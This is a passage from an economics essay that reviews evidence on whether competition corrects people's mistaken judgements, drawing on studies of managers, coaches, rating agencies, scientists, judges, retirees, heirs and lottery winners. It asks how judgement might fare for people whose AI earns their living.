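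The managers' knowledge seems to have depended mainly on what they needed to know. They were much better informed about prices that directly affected their sales. Afrouzi reports that their average error was 1.16 points for inflation in their own industry and 3.50 points for inflation in the whole economy. Coibion and colleagues found smaller errors at firms that expected to change their prices soon, while a manager's education and income made almost no difference.

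They also reasoned sensibly when given the facts. The researchers told some managers the central bank's inflation target, recent inflation or professional forecasts. Managers moved their forecasts towards the new information, and those who had been less certain generally moved further. This suggests that most of them had been wrong because they had not looked for the information. But few stayed interested in inflation. In a later experiment, managers who learned the target lowered their forecasts for the coming year, but six months later their forecasts were no different from other managers'.

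Even so, the false belief affected hiring and investment. Firms that had overestimated the target and then learned the truth hired and invested less, relative to their plans, than similar firms that the researchers told nothing. Nobody knows whether this made them more profitable. But competition had not led these managers to check a belief that was probably worth checking, since it changed how many people they hired and the central bank publishes the correct figure.

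### Paying more for the right answer

If people make mistakes because being right isn't worth the effort, a large enough reward should correct those mistakes. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where they could afford to offer more than a month's income for a correct answer. Each student first answered two questions for no reward, then two questions of a different kind for a possible bonus of either $1.30 or $130.

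One question was how likely a woman is to have breast cancer if she tests positive when screened at age 40. One percent of women screened at that age have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80 percent of women with cancer and 9.6 percent of women without it. The answer is just under 8 percent. Of every 1,000 women screened, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but about 95 of the other 990 also test positive, so only 8 of the about 103 women who test positive have cancer. Many people give a high figure because the test is usually right.

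Other students chose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, or answered short trick questions in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. The researchers used both everyday and abstract versions of some problems.

| Task | Average time per question, $1.30 bonus | Average time, $130 bonus | Correct, $1.30 bonus | Correct, $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability problem, in percentages | 303 seconds | 445 seconds | 11% | 8% |
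| Probability problem, in numbers of people | 369 seconds | 560 seconds | 25% | 33% |
| Card problem, abstract | 175 seconds | 227 seconds | 19% | 14% |
| Card problem, everyday | 106 seconds | 135 seconds | 59% | 62% |
| Trick questions | 157 seconds | 213 seconds | 38% | 48% |

Students spent about 40 percent longer on each question when the bonus was $130. Only the trick questions showed a statistically significant gain in accuracy. In a sixth task, an irrelevant number influenced students' estimates just as strongly when the bonus was high. A group of 68 researchers and Harvard students had predicted that the larger bonus would improve performance by about 25 percent.

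Slowing down helps most on the trick questions, because a person who distrusts their first answer can usually work out the right one. But someone who doesn't know how to combine the two probabilities in the cancer problem can spend seven minutes on it and still not know the answer.

The experiment tested only the effect of motive. The students had no competitors to copy, only two paid questions to practise on, and no way to hire a statistician. A hospital that kept misreading test results could copy its competitors, get more practice or hire a statistician, and it might lose patients to a rival that read the results correctly. The experiment therefore shows that fear of losing is not enough to correct this kind of error, but it does not rule out that other parts of competition could correct it.

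### Football coaches and supermarket chains

If competition corrects mistakes anywhere, it should do so among American football coaches, who have strong motives, years of practice and rivals whose every decision is on television. Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, chose them for that reason. Their average salary was about $3 million, and more than a fifth of them lost or left their jobs each year.

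In American football, a team has four attempts to advance ten yards and loses the ball if it fails. On the fourth attempt, most coaches have the team kick the ball instead, through the posts for three points (a field goal) or far down the field so that the other team starts a long way from scoring. Romer used records of 732 games from 1998 to 2000 to work out when kicking was the better choice.

The clearest case comes early in a game, when a team on its fourth attempt is two yards from the opponent's goal line. A field goal is almost certain to bring 3 points. Trying for a touchdown succeeds about three times in seven and brings 7, so the average is also 3. But the two choices leave the opponent in different positions. After either kind of score it receives a kickoff, which Romer values at 0.6 points. After a failed attempt it has the ball right in front of its own goal line, and on Romer's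 figures that is worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. The full comparison is therefore:

field goal: 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 points

touchdown attempt: 3/7 × (7 − 0.6) + 4/7 × 1.5 ≈ 3.6 points

Romer estimated that going for the touchdown would raise a team's chance of winning by about 3 percentage points, which is a lot for a single play. Coaches kicked in all nine such situations in his records. They were also far too cautious elsewhere on the field.

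The coaches may have misjudged the odds, or they may have wanted something besides winning. Marginal Revolution's *Do football coaches maximize returns?* (2006) quotes Romer's suggestion that coaches also care about their chance of winning at each point during the game, and hate to see it fall after a failed gamble. Notre Dame Magazine's *Far Afield* reports that most professional coaches know of Romer's work, and quotes the writer Michael Lewis's view that following it would be "a risky career move". A coach who loses by doing something unusual attracts more attention than one who loses in the usual way. If this is the reason, the coaches judged the odds well enough but still made decisions that hurt their teams.

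Aaron Schatz, who ran a football statistics website, objected in Scientific American that opponents would defend differently if teams gambled more often, which would change the odds. Romer had considered such reactions and found that they did not alter the main result. Even so, the number of fourth-down gambles stayed roughly level between 2002 and 2006. Coaches have gambled much more since the late 2010s, as teams have come to rely on statistical advisers. The league eventually corrected much of the error, but this took more than a decade after Romer published his analysis.

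Shops are a less public example. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow reported in 2019 that most American food, drugstore and general retail chains charge almost the same prices in all their stores, even though customers are much more sensitive to price in some areas than in others. They estimated that this costs the median chain $16 million a year in profit. People in the industry often mentioned managers' inertia and concern for the brand's image as reasons.

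The chains may have less to correct than this suggests. Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Lin (2019), in *Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets*, estimated demand for 2,000 brands and found that customers' sensitivity to price varies less between stores of one chain than between stores of different chains. They also found that a retailer's own sales data are too noisy to show reliably which of its stores differ. A manager who leaves prices alone because she can't tell which store should raise them isn't ignoring information she could easily get. But if the $16 million is real, competition is unlikely to expose it, because when nearly every chain prices the same way, none loses customers to a chain that prices better.

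### Practice with quick results

Trading seems to remove one error, the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. At a sports-card show, the economist John List gave visitors one of two souvenirs of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. Each person had an even chance of starting with the souvenir they liked less, so about half should have swapped. In results published in 2003, about 45 percent of professional dealers did, but fewer than a quarter of ordinary collectors did.

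Collectors who traded often behaved much like the dealers. These collectors might have traded often because they were never attached to their possessions, so List later gave some randomly chosen people extra trading experience. They became less reluctant to swap, which suggests that practice was at least part of the cause.

A card dealer makes many similar trades and soon finds out whether they were good ones, but what the dealer learns may not correct other errors. In an experiment reported in 2005, Michael Haigh and List offered students and professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade a series of bets that were favourable overall. Both groups staked less when they saw the result of each bet separately, because the individual losses put them off. The traders made this mistake to a greater degree than the students, even though they had survived for years in one of the most competitive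 markets in the world.

### False beliefs that cost nothing

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, has argued that people choose some of their errors. In his view, people hold some false beliefs because they are comforting, flattering or a sign of loyalty, and they give these beliefs up when being wrong would hurt them badly. Caplan calls it "rational irrationality" when someone indulges a false belief because it does them almost no harm.

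A person who enjoys a false belief would turn down a better forecast even if it were free. The monopolist with the cheap inflation forecast is only saving money on information, and would gladly take a better forecast for free, as the New Zealand managers did.

Voting is Caplan's main example. Suppose a voter favours a trade policy that would cost her $20,000, and her vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election. Her mistaken vote costs her, on average,

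$20,000 × 1/10,000,000 = $0.002

If she made the same mistake running her own shop, she would lose the whole $20,000. She may therefore reason carefully about her stock and carelessly about tariffs. Caplan argues that this explains why the public's disagreements with economists tend to run in one direction, for example towards suspicion of foreign trade. Ignorance alone would produce errors in both directions, and many would cancel out.

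If Caplan is right, people should become more accurate when they have more to lose by being wrong. John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues tested this in 2015 by paying Americans small sums for correct answers to factual questions about politics, such as how the economy had done under a particular president. Democrats and Republicans usually answer such questions in ways that favour their own side. Payment cut the gap between the two parties' answers by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap fell by about 80 percent.

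The people who changed their answers may never have believed the first ones, so this is weaker support for Caplan than it looks. A Republican who says that unemployment rose under a Democratic president may be cheering for his party, and a dollar is enough to make him stop. The effect of paying for "don't know" suggests that many others had no real belief and guessed the answer that favored their party. In both cases payment changes what people say without making them better informed.

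Later work found a smaller effect. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar reported in 2021 that payment narrowed the gap between the parties only modestly, and concluded that much of the gap reflected sincere belief. Offering a dollar in a survey is also a weak test of Caplan's theory, because it gives people a reason to be accurate for a few seconds after they have spent years choosing which news to read.

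Andrea Robbett and Peter Hans Matthews tested the theory more directly in 2018 by varying how much each answer counted. Some participants earned money if their own answer to a political question was correct. Others voted in a group and earned money if the majority was correct. The voters gave more partisan answers, as Caplan would expect, though these answers too could be cheering for a party rather than sincere belief.

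A person buffered by AI is only partly like Caplan's voter. Caplan's theory predicts that members of Bob's community will indulge false beliefs about farming more once an AI runs the farms. But each of them still decides alone what to do with a fortune, and a mistake there wastes all of it. The theory predicts that they will take care with that decision, provided they can feel what they would lose. A farmer soon loses income after a bad harvest, but someone who gives a fortune to a misconceived cause may never realize it was a mistake.

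### How far a correction spreads

People who learn to be accurate under competition might also be more accurate on questions where nobody competes. If so, earning a living could help keep their beliefs accurate about much more than their work, and they would lose this benefit once an AI earned their living for them.

Jame, Markov and Wolfe tested whether competition makes stock analysts less biased. They studied what happened when Estimize, an open website that collects short-term earnings forecasts from the public, began to cover a company. Professional analysts' short-term forecasts became less biased and more accurate, and bias fell most for companies that few analysts had covered before. The analysts' longer-term forecasts and their recommendations to buy or sell remained just as biased.

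Estimize did not compete with the analysts on longer-term forecasts, which might also have improved if it had. But the same analysts were judging the same companies, and being more careful about this quarter's earnings did not make them more careful about later years. The Chicago traders fit the same pattern, as do the New Zealand managers, who knew prices in their own industry but not in the country as a whole.

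Competition therefore seems to correct an error when the person who made it soon suffers a measurable loss and is able to do better. It is slow to correct errors that a whole industry shares, and does little about errors whose harm is hidden or falls mainly on other people. Mistakes about what a fortune is for meet none of the conditions that make correction likely, so competition probably does little to improve individuals' views on that question even now. Any check it provides must come mostly from selection, as in Christiano's stories.

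## When competition makes decisions worse

In a competition, a decision-maker's losses depend on whoever picks the winner, such as a customer, an investor, a voter or a journal editor. Rivals have a reason to be right if that person wants a correct answer and can recognise one. But if the person wants something else, rivals have a reason to supply that instead, and anyone who insists on accuracy loses business. Competition can also reward whoever finishes first, which puts those who take time to be careful at a disadvantage.

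English hospitals that competed on price neglected care that buyers could not see. In other markets, buyers can tell how accurate the work is and prefer it to be less accurate.

### Customers who want to pass

New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions. The state wants to find the cars that pollute, but the driver chooses the garage and wants to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other testing stations. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the following year, and a garage that loses a driver also loses years of repair work.

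Each additional station within a fifth of a mile raised the pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Only about 7 percent of cars fail, so each extra station led to a pass for roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The increase was concentrated among older cars, whose results are easier for a mechanic to fake. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, have no customers to lose, and they did not pass more cars when more stations were nearby.

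The state fixes the price of a vehicle test, so garages can't attract drivers by charging less. They make the test easier to pass instead. Fixed prices do seem to have helped hospital patients in England.

The effect in New York is tiny, possibly because most garages there already had competitors. In Chile, the government decides how many firms may test cars in each area, and about half of the areas have only one. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, used 15 million inspections to study what happened when the government let in another firm. The share of older cars passing the emissions test at the existing firms rose from 90 to about 95 percent, roughly halving the share that failed. The effect was largest where one firm had done all the testing. Air pollution rose by about 20 percent in areas that gained a competitor.

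Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new station opened, while the existing firm was still the only choice. American power plants also changed before their rivals arrived, but they became more efficient. Barahona and colleagues recommend making firms bid for a contract to be the only firm in each area. The winner would not lose customers to a more lenient station, though it could still lose its contract for cheating.

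### Borrowers who pay for their own ratings

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a company is to repay its debts. The company usually pays for the rating and wants a high one, because that lets it borrow more cheaply. Investors want an accurate rating but use it for free.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, grew large enough to challenge them. In a typical industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares them. Where Fitch gained more of the market, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted bond yields and defaults less accurately. In one comparison, when Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated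 as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew, which suggests that defaults there were not harder to predict. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. Suppose an agency can earn an extra $1 million by flattering a client, with a 10 percent chance of damaging its reputation and losing future profits worth $20 million. The expected loss is $2 million, so the agency earns more by being honest. If a new rival reduces those future profits to $8 million, the expected loss falls to $800,000, which is less than the $1 million gained from flattery.

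The result is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no link between Fitch's share and higher ratings once they allowed for unmeasured differences between industries. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* reports that the two older agencies' ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. The effect may therefore depend on which agency is the new rival.

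Stock analysts became more biased when they had fewer rivals, the opposite of what Becker and Milbourn found for rating agencies. Becker and Milbourn point to two differences. Investors who use analysts' advice pay for it indirectly, and a company's next earnings report soon shows whether an analyst was right. A bond may not mature for 20 years, so a rating agency can flatter its clients for a long time before anyone can be sure its ratings were too high.

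The garages and the agencies may have judged as well as before. A mechanic who fakes a result knows that the car is dirty, and an agency may know that a rating is too generous. Both still decide badly by the standard of their stated purpose, accurate reporting.

### Scientists who fear a rival will publish first

Haste can make the work worse. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. They deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which records how precise each result is and how well it fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein (2025) used these records in *Race to the Bottom* to measure the quality of the scientists' work separately from its importance.

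They measured each protein's importance by using what was known about it beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would receive. Proteins near the top of this ranking were 60 percent more likely to attract rival teams than those near the bottom. Scientists finished the structures of the top proteins more than two months faster, but the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

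Important proteins may also be harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups published papers on only about a fifth of their structures and cared less about being first. Their work was about as good as other scientists' on unimportant proteins and clearly better on important ones. If difficulty affects both kinds of team equally, competition accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.7 standard deviations. It could account for more, because the government-funded groups may have cared somewhat about being first.

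In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein also told researchers in several fields to expect different levels of competition on a project. Those who expected more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. These answers are only scientists' predictions of their own behavior, but they do rule out difficult proteins as the whole explanation for the pattern.

Other teams later redid many of the poor structures and recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to start again with new crystals. If a hasty team spends six months on a structure that a careful team would need a year to do well, someone else must then spend another year to get the better result. Hill and Stein estimate that this repetition has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. They do not conclude that science should have less competition overall, because competition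 probably also makes scientists work harder.

The field once had an informal remedy. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually avoided working on it. This custom resembled the truce that Christiano thought too demanding for rivals to keep. It broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained.

### Managers who cannot wait

Pressure to show results too soon can also hurt a company. Managers who fear a takeover may give up a profitable long-term project to keep this year's earnings high, which critics call short-termism. Stein's *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* (1988) showed how this could happen even though the threat of takeover is supposed to discipline managers.

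The problem arises because shareholders know less than the manager. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100, and a research project would eventually make them worth $105. The project lowers this year's earnings. Shareholders can't tell whether earnings are low because of research or because the business is failing, so the price drops to $90. A raider who has worked out the truth offers $95, and the shareholders gladly accept. If *p* is the chance of such a bid, starting the project gives them an average of

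95*p* + 105(1 − *p*) = 105 − 10*p*

dollars a share. This is less than $100 if a bid is more likely than not. A manager who understands the project perfectly and cares only about the shareholders should then cancel it. In Stein's model, the size of the problem depends on what shareholders believe, how much raiders know and how badly managers want to keep control.

*Do Antitakeover Provisions Spur Corporate Innovation?* (Chemmanur and Tian, 2018) tested whether protection from takeover encourages long-term projects, using close shareholder votes on whether to remove a company's takeover defences. Companies where a proposal wins 51 percent of the vote are probably similar to those where it wins 49 percent, so the result is close to random. Companies that narrowly voted to remove a defence produced fewer patents over the next three years than those that narrowly kept it, and other inventors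 cited those patents less. The effect was stronger for companies that outsiders found hard to assess, as Stein's argument would predict.

Other evidence conflicts with this. *Shark Repellents and Managerial Myopia* reports that companies spent less on research, relative to sales, after they adopted takeover defences. Studies of the state takeover laws also have conflicting results, and *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes* (2014) concludes that serious errors make those results unreliable. The close votes are a better test because they do not depend on those laws. But even in the close votes, Chemmanur and Tian found that defences were associated with higher company value only at very innovative companies, and with lower value at most companies. A quiet life and short-termism may therefore both be problems, for different kinds of company.

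### Too little competition and too much

If competition encourages some firms to innovate and discourages others, innovation may rise and then fall as competition increases. Philippe Aghion and four co-authors proposed this "inverted U" in 2005. In their model, a firm decides whether to innovate by comparing the profit it would make after innovating with its current profit.

Suppose two firms with equally good technology each earn $4 million, and either could earn $10 million by pulling ahead. Innovating is then worth $6 million. If customers become more willing to switch, the equal firms might earn only $1 million each, while a leader would still earn $9 million. Innovating is now worth $8 million, because it lets a firm escape the competition. But a firm that has fallen behind and earns nothing has less reason to catch up, because doing so would now earn it only $1 million instead of $4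 million.

The balance between these effects changes as competition increases. When competition is weak, equal firms have little reason to pull ahead, so most industries consist of equals, and more competition would encourage them to innovate. When competition is fierce, some firms soon pull ahead and the rest give up. Most industries then have a leader and a follower, and more competition reduces innovation.

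British data matched the prediction. Patent counts, weighted by later citations, rose as average profit margins fell from about 13 percent to about 5 percent, then declined as margins fell further. Aghion and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatisation.

Later results are mixed. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) lists studies from France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and South Africa that support the inverted U. But Aamir Hashmi found that more competition went with less innovation in the United States, while a study of Spanish firms found the opposite. Juan Correa reanalysed the original data and found a positive relationship before 1982 and none afterwards. Griffith and Van Reenen judge that the inverted U "has held up reasonably well",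 and that more competition usually goes with more innovation. Griffith was one of Aghion's co-authors, so this verdict is not neutral. The evidence that competition can reduce innovation in some industries is fairly good, but the curve does not reliably show how much competition a particular industry needs.

It says even less about judgement. A firm that abandons research because it would no longer pay may be making a perfectly sensible decision.

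### Central banks and judges

Governments sometimes protect decision-makers deliberately, as universities do when they give professors tenure. If competition for votes distorts decisions, removing it should improve them.

Politicians facing an election have a reason to want low interest rates, because low rates tend to raise spending and employment before they raise prices. Many governments therefore let an independent central bank set rates. In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 percent in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Countries with independent central banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment.

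Adam Posen objected that the same political forces might explain both central bank independence and low inflation. Where banks and other financial firms strongly oppose inflation, they may persuade the government to protect the central bank and also to keep prices stable. The comparison of 16 countries can't rule this out, but Britain offers some evidence that it isn't the whole explanation. When the government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997, bond prices immediately implied that investors expected lower inflation in the long run. Britain's politics had not changed enough overnight to explain this, although a new government had just taken office. But investors' expectations don't show how well the Bank went on to make decisions.

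Many American judges have to win elections to keep their jobs. In a 2013 study of judges in Washington State, Carlos Berdejó and Noam Yuchtman found that sentences for serious crimes were about 10 percent longer at the end of a judge's term than at the beginning. Judges who were about to retire showed no such pattern. Most of the judges in the study never face an opponent, so the fear of attracting one seems to be enough to change the sentences they give.

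Christian Dippel and Michael Poyker later examined sentencing in ten states and found the pattern in some but not others. The seriousness of a robbery doesn't depend on the date of the next election, so at least some of these sentences must be wrong. But the longer sentences may not be the worse ones, because judges may be too lenient when no election is near, and voters may correct them.

### What protected bodies still had

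The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked whether good values can survive competition, and these cases raise a similar question about good judgement. They might seem to refute Christiano's worry, because someone whose AI competes for her has no customers to flatter, no election to win and no need to rush to publish. Relief from these pressures could well improve her decisions.

But the protected bodies that performed well in these studies generally also had a mandate, meaning a purpose that someone else had set for them. They had professional colleagues who could judge their work, and many had to publish their results or reasons. A study can show that one of these helped only if it compares people who have it with people who do not.

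| Comparison | What differed | What both sides had |
|---|---|---|
| Chilean testing firms before and after a rival arrived | Whether drivers could go elsewhere | Official rules, and a contract they could lose |
| Government-funded and other protein researchers | Concern about being first, but also mandate and funding | Scientific training and a public database |
| Countries with more and less independent central banks | Legal independence, and much else about the countries | Professional economists and some public scrutiny |
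| Washington judges early and late in their terms | How soon they faced an election | Sentencing guidelines, other judges and courts of appeal |

The Chilean firms and Washington judges provide the clearest evidence that removing a harmful pressure can help, because little else changed. But since the rules and appeal courts stayed the same, we can't tell from these cases how much they contributed. A judge with no election to fear might sentence carefully because a higher court could overturn the decision, or might do so even if no court could.

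It's unclear from the protein study whether the government-funded groups did better work because they had fewer rivals or because they had a different mandate. Publication alone can't explain their advantage, since the other scientists used the same database. It's also hard to separate the value of a central bank's mandate from that of its independence. Britain's 1997 reform combined independence with published minutes and an inflation target set by the government, so the reaction of bond prices can't show which of these reassured investors.

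None of these studies follows a protected body that lost its mandate, its colleagues and its duty to publish, so they can't show that protection alone produces good judgement. A mandate isn't enough either, because many Italian public bodies overpaid for computers despite having one. A person whose AI competes for her may not even have a mandate, since nobody else decides what her fortune is for.

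## People whose living no longer depends on performing well

Evidence from mines, power companies and hospitals is an imperfect guide to how protection from competition would affect a person. In most models, slack arises because an owner can't see whether a manager is trying, but someone who manages her own money doesn't answer to an owner. A firm can also improve by replacing its managers, as one of the Egyptian oil refineries did, but a person can't replace her own mind.

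Better evidence would come from people whose income has become secure, ideally through luck or a general rule. Someone who makes a fortune and stops working at 40 was probably unusual to begin with. Researchers would test these people's judgement as well as count the hours they work. Pensioners, heirs, lottery winners, people on a guaranteed income and professors with tenure each come close to this ideal in some respects.

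### What retirement does to memory

Pensioners receive a state pension every month, however bad their decisions are. But comparing them with workers of the same age is misleading, because people whose memory is failing may retire early. In *Mental Retirement* (2009), Rohwedder and Willis tried to avoid this problem by using differences between countries' pension rules.

Rohwedder and Willis used 2004 surveys from the United States, England and 11 other European countries to compare the memory of people aged 60 to 64, who could already draw a pension in some countries but not in others. An interviewer read out ten nouns, and people repeated as many as they could, once immediately and again about five minutes later, for a score between 0 and 20. Governments don't set pension ages based on how well their citizens remember words, so if people that age remember less in countries with early pensions,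 retirement is a plausible cause.

Across these countries, when the share of people who could draw an early pension was 10 percentage points higher, the share without paid work was 5.2 points higher and the average score was 0.36 words lower. If pensions affect memory only by letting people stop work, the effect of not working is

−0.36 / 0.052 ≈ −6.9 words

Their main estimate, which uses individual records and the ages at which people qualify for early and full pensions, was smaller, at −4.7 words. That is still about half the average score of just under 10, and nearly 1.5 standard deviations. Rohwedder and Willis also cite estimates that fluid intelligence, which includes memory and abstract reasoning, falls by about 0.8 standard deviations between the ages of 20 and 60. Taken at face value, the two figures mean that not working does more damage than forty years of ageing. That is hard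 to believe, even though some of the people they counted as retired had not worked for many years, or ever.

They suggested that home may be less stimulating than work, or that people may stop learning before they retire because new skills will soon be useless to them. A 50-year-old American who expects to work until 65 has more reason to master a new system than an Italian who expects to stop at 57. If the second explanation is right, protection from competition can weaken people's skills years before it begins.

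Bingley and Martinello (2013), in *Mental retirement and schooling*, found that differences in schooling, which Rohwedder and Willis had not allowed for, explain much of the effect. Pension ages vary with years of schooling, both between countries and between men and women. If people in countries with early pensions had less schooling, they would remember fewer words at 60 even if none of them had retired.

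Later results are mixed. White, Arp and Coe (2025) reviewed the research in *Retirement and Cognitive Function in Later Life* and concluded that most studies find that retirement either has no effect on cognitive function or harms it, while a few find benefits for people in manual jobs or skilled trades. In an earlier draft of the review, Coe, Arp and White (2025) judged that only 12 of 42 studies had a low risk of bias. Studies that accounted for ill people retiring early, and for education and sex, were more likely to find no significant effect.

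Fabrizio Mazzonna and Franco Peracchi found in 2017 that each year of retirement lowered test scores by 6 percent of a standard deviation, but that people leaving very physically demanding jobs immediately gained half a standard deviation. A 2012 study based on early-retirement offers from some American employers found that retirement improved blue-collar workers' scores and had no significant effect on those of white-collar workers. These results would make sense if retirement harms people by taking away mental exercise and helps them by ending physical strain.

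But newer evidence doesn't fit that explanation. Sato, Noguchi and Inoue (2025), in *Heterogeneity in the association between retirement and cognitive function*, followed people in 19 countries who were all working at the start. Retirees later recalled slightly fewer words than workers, 10.8 against 11.1. But when the researchers used pension ages to isolate the effect of retiring, they estimated that it improved recall by about 1.35 words. Professionals and clerks tended to benefit most, and manual and service workers least. So two studies that used the same 20-point test and the same kind of pension rules reached opposite conclusions about whether retirement harms memory. They covered different years and defined retirement differently, and Sato and colleagues adjusted for how well people remembered words before retiring.

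Few of these studies measured anything closer to judgement than memory. One exception, *Retirement as risk or relief?*, reports that reasoning ability and memory improved after retirement among people who retired at 61 and declined among those who retired at 69. One might expect the early retirers to lose more if work kept minds sharp, but abilities fall faster around 69 anyway, and most of those who retired then had presumably chosen when to stop.

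Kouchekinia, Neumark and Bruckner (2026), in *Increasing Employment in Pre-Retirement Years Slows Cognitive Decline*, studied American men who were too young for a state pension. When the car industry shrinks nationally, men in areas that depend on car factories lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to their memory. Men's employment falls by 18 percentage points between ages 51 and 61. The researchers estimate that halving this fall would raise the average cognitive score by a tenth of a standard deviation, about as much as men normally lose over those years.

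Only 9 more men in every 100 would be working, so if they alone accounted for the improvement, each would have to score about 1.1 standard deviations higher (0.1/0.09). Such a large figure suggests that local slumps also affect men who keep their jobs, or affect people through something other than job loss. Men who lose their jobs before they can draw a pension usually lose income too, so their decline may be due to worry or hardship, which a secure income would prevent.

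Even a reliable effect on memory would be only weak evidence about judgement. Rohwedder and Willis note that crystallised intelligence, the knowledge people gain from education and experience, peaks at about 35 and then declines very slowly. A retired accountant who remembers eight words where she once remembered ten can probably still recognise a bad investment. Retirement also takes away people's routine and colleagues along with the pressure to perform, and people fill the gap in different ways. Americans aged 65 to 74 watch about four hours of television a day, but a retired person could spend that time studying history or running a charity.

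### Heirs who take over the family firm

Inheritance lets some people get a job without having to be the best candidate. In 2007 Morten Bennedsen and colleagues studied what happens when Danish companies give the top job to a relative of the departing chief executive. They could not simply compare these companies with others, because a family may be more likely to keep the job in the family when business is good, or when the company is in too much trouble to attract an outsider.

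To estimate how family succession affects profits, researchers used the sex of the departing chief executive's first child, which is a matter of chance and has no obvious effect on the company's later profits. In 5,000 successions, having a first-born boy raised the probability of a family succession from 30 to 40 percent, according to their article for the Global Network for Advanced Management (2017). Family successions reduced operating profit as a share of the company's assets by at least 4 percentage points.

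The first child's sex can help show how family succession affects profits. Suppose that profits after a succession average 8 percent of assets where the first child was a girl and 7.6 percent where it was a boy, and that the second group has only 10 more family successors per 100 companies. If those 10 successions explain the whole difference, they must have lowered profits at their companies by an average of 0.4/0.1, or 4 percentage points. VoxDev's *Dynastic family CEO successions lead to worse management* reports similar results from a later survey of over 2,700 firms, many of them in emerging economies.

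Companies run by heirs would tend to do worse even if financial security did the heirs no harm, because families choose from a small pool. Suppose that candidates' ability follows a bell curve and that heirs are no better or worse than other candidates on average. On average, a company that picks the best of ten candidates will get someone about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, while a family with one child will get someone at the mean.

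Profits fell around the time of the succession, which fits this explanation fairly well. If heirs slowly became careless in a job they could not lose, performance should worsen over many years. But an heir might also have become careless long before taking the job. Francisco Pérez-González found in 2006 that, among American companies, performance fell mainly where the heir had not attended a selective college. Those heirs may have been less able, or some may have neglected their studies because they knew a job was waiting. Researchers could try to separate these two possibilities by comparing heirs who had always expected the job with those who got it unexpectedly, for example after an older sibling died.

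An heir is a poor match for someone whose AI competes for them, because the heir's company usually still has competitors. The heir was protected from rivals for the job, but the company then had to compete under a weaker manager. Some families may also have known that an outsider would earn more and accepted lower profits to keep control.

### Lottery winners and people on a guaranteed income

Lotteries come closer to an experiment, because chance decides which players win. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, studied a large group of Swedish lottery players. Winners immediately began earning modestly less from work, and the reduction lasted. It was similar across sexes, ages and education levels. Winners reduced their earnings more than their spouses did, which suggests that couples don't treat a prize as entirely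 shared.

The researchers used a model to estimate lifetime effects from these results. For each extra $100, a 20-year-old later earns about $17 less and a 60-year-old about $4 less. A 20-year-old who won $100,000 would therefore earn about $17,000 less over their working life, so most of the prize would be extra money to spend or save.

Someone with more money needs the next pay cheque less and may reasonably prefer a free afternoon, so earning less after a win isn't a sign of bad judgement. This is the leisure that Stigler said economists were mistaking for waste, and here the person who enjoys it is also the one who gives up the income.

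Investment choices are slightly better evidence about judgement. In 2021 Joseph Briggs and colleagues reported that a windfall of $150,000 made Swedish lottery players who had owned no shares 12 percentage points more likely to own some. A standard model of saving predicted a much larger increase. The winners had far more to gain from learning about shares, but most did not start investing in them. Players who already owned shares were about as likely as before to own them. The results don't suggest that wealth made people worse investors, but they do show that people often keep their habits when they have more at stake.

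Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, studied a US trial that gave 1,000 people on low incomes an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. The larger payments reduced recipients' other income by about $2,000 a year, or about 18 cents for each dollar they received above the comparison group's payments.

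Recipients did not seem to replace the lost work with anything else economists would call productive. They were not significantly more likely to complete a degree, although the estimated effects were generally larger for younger people. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference then disappeared. The Editors' *How “Effective” Is Guaranteed Income?* quotes another paper from the trial, which found no improvement in physical health and no increase in sleep or exercise.

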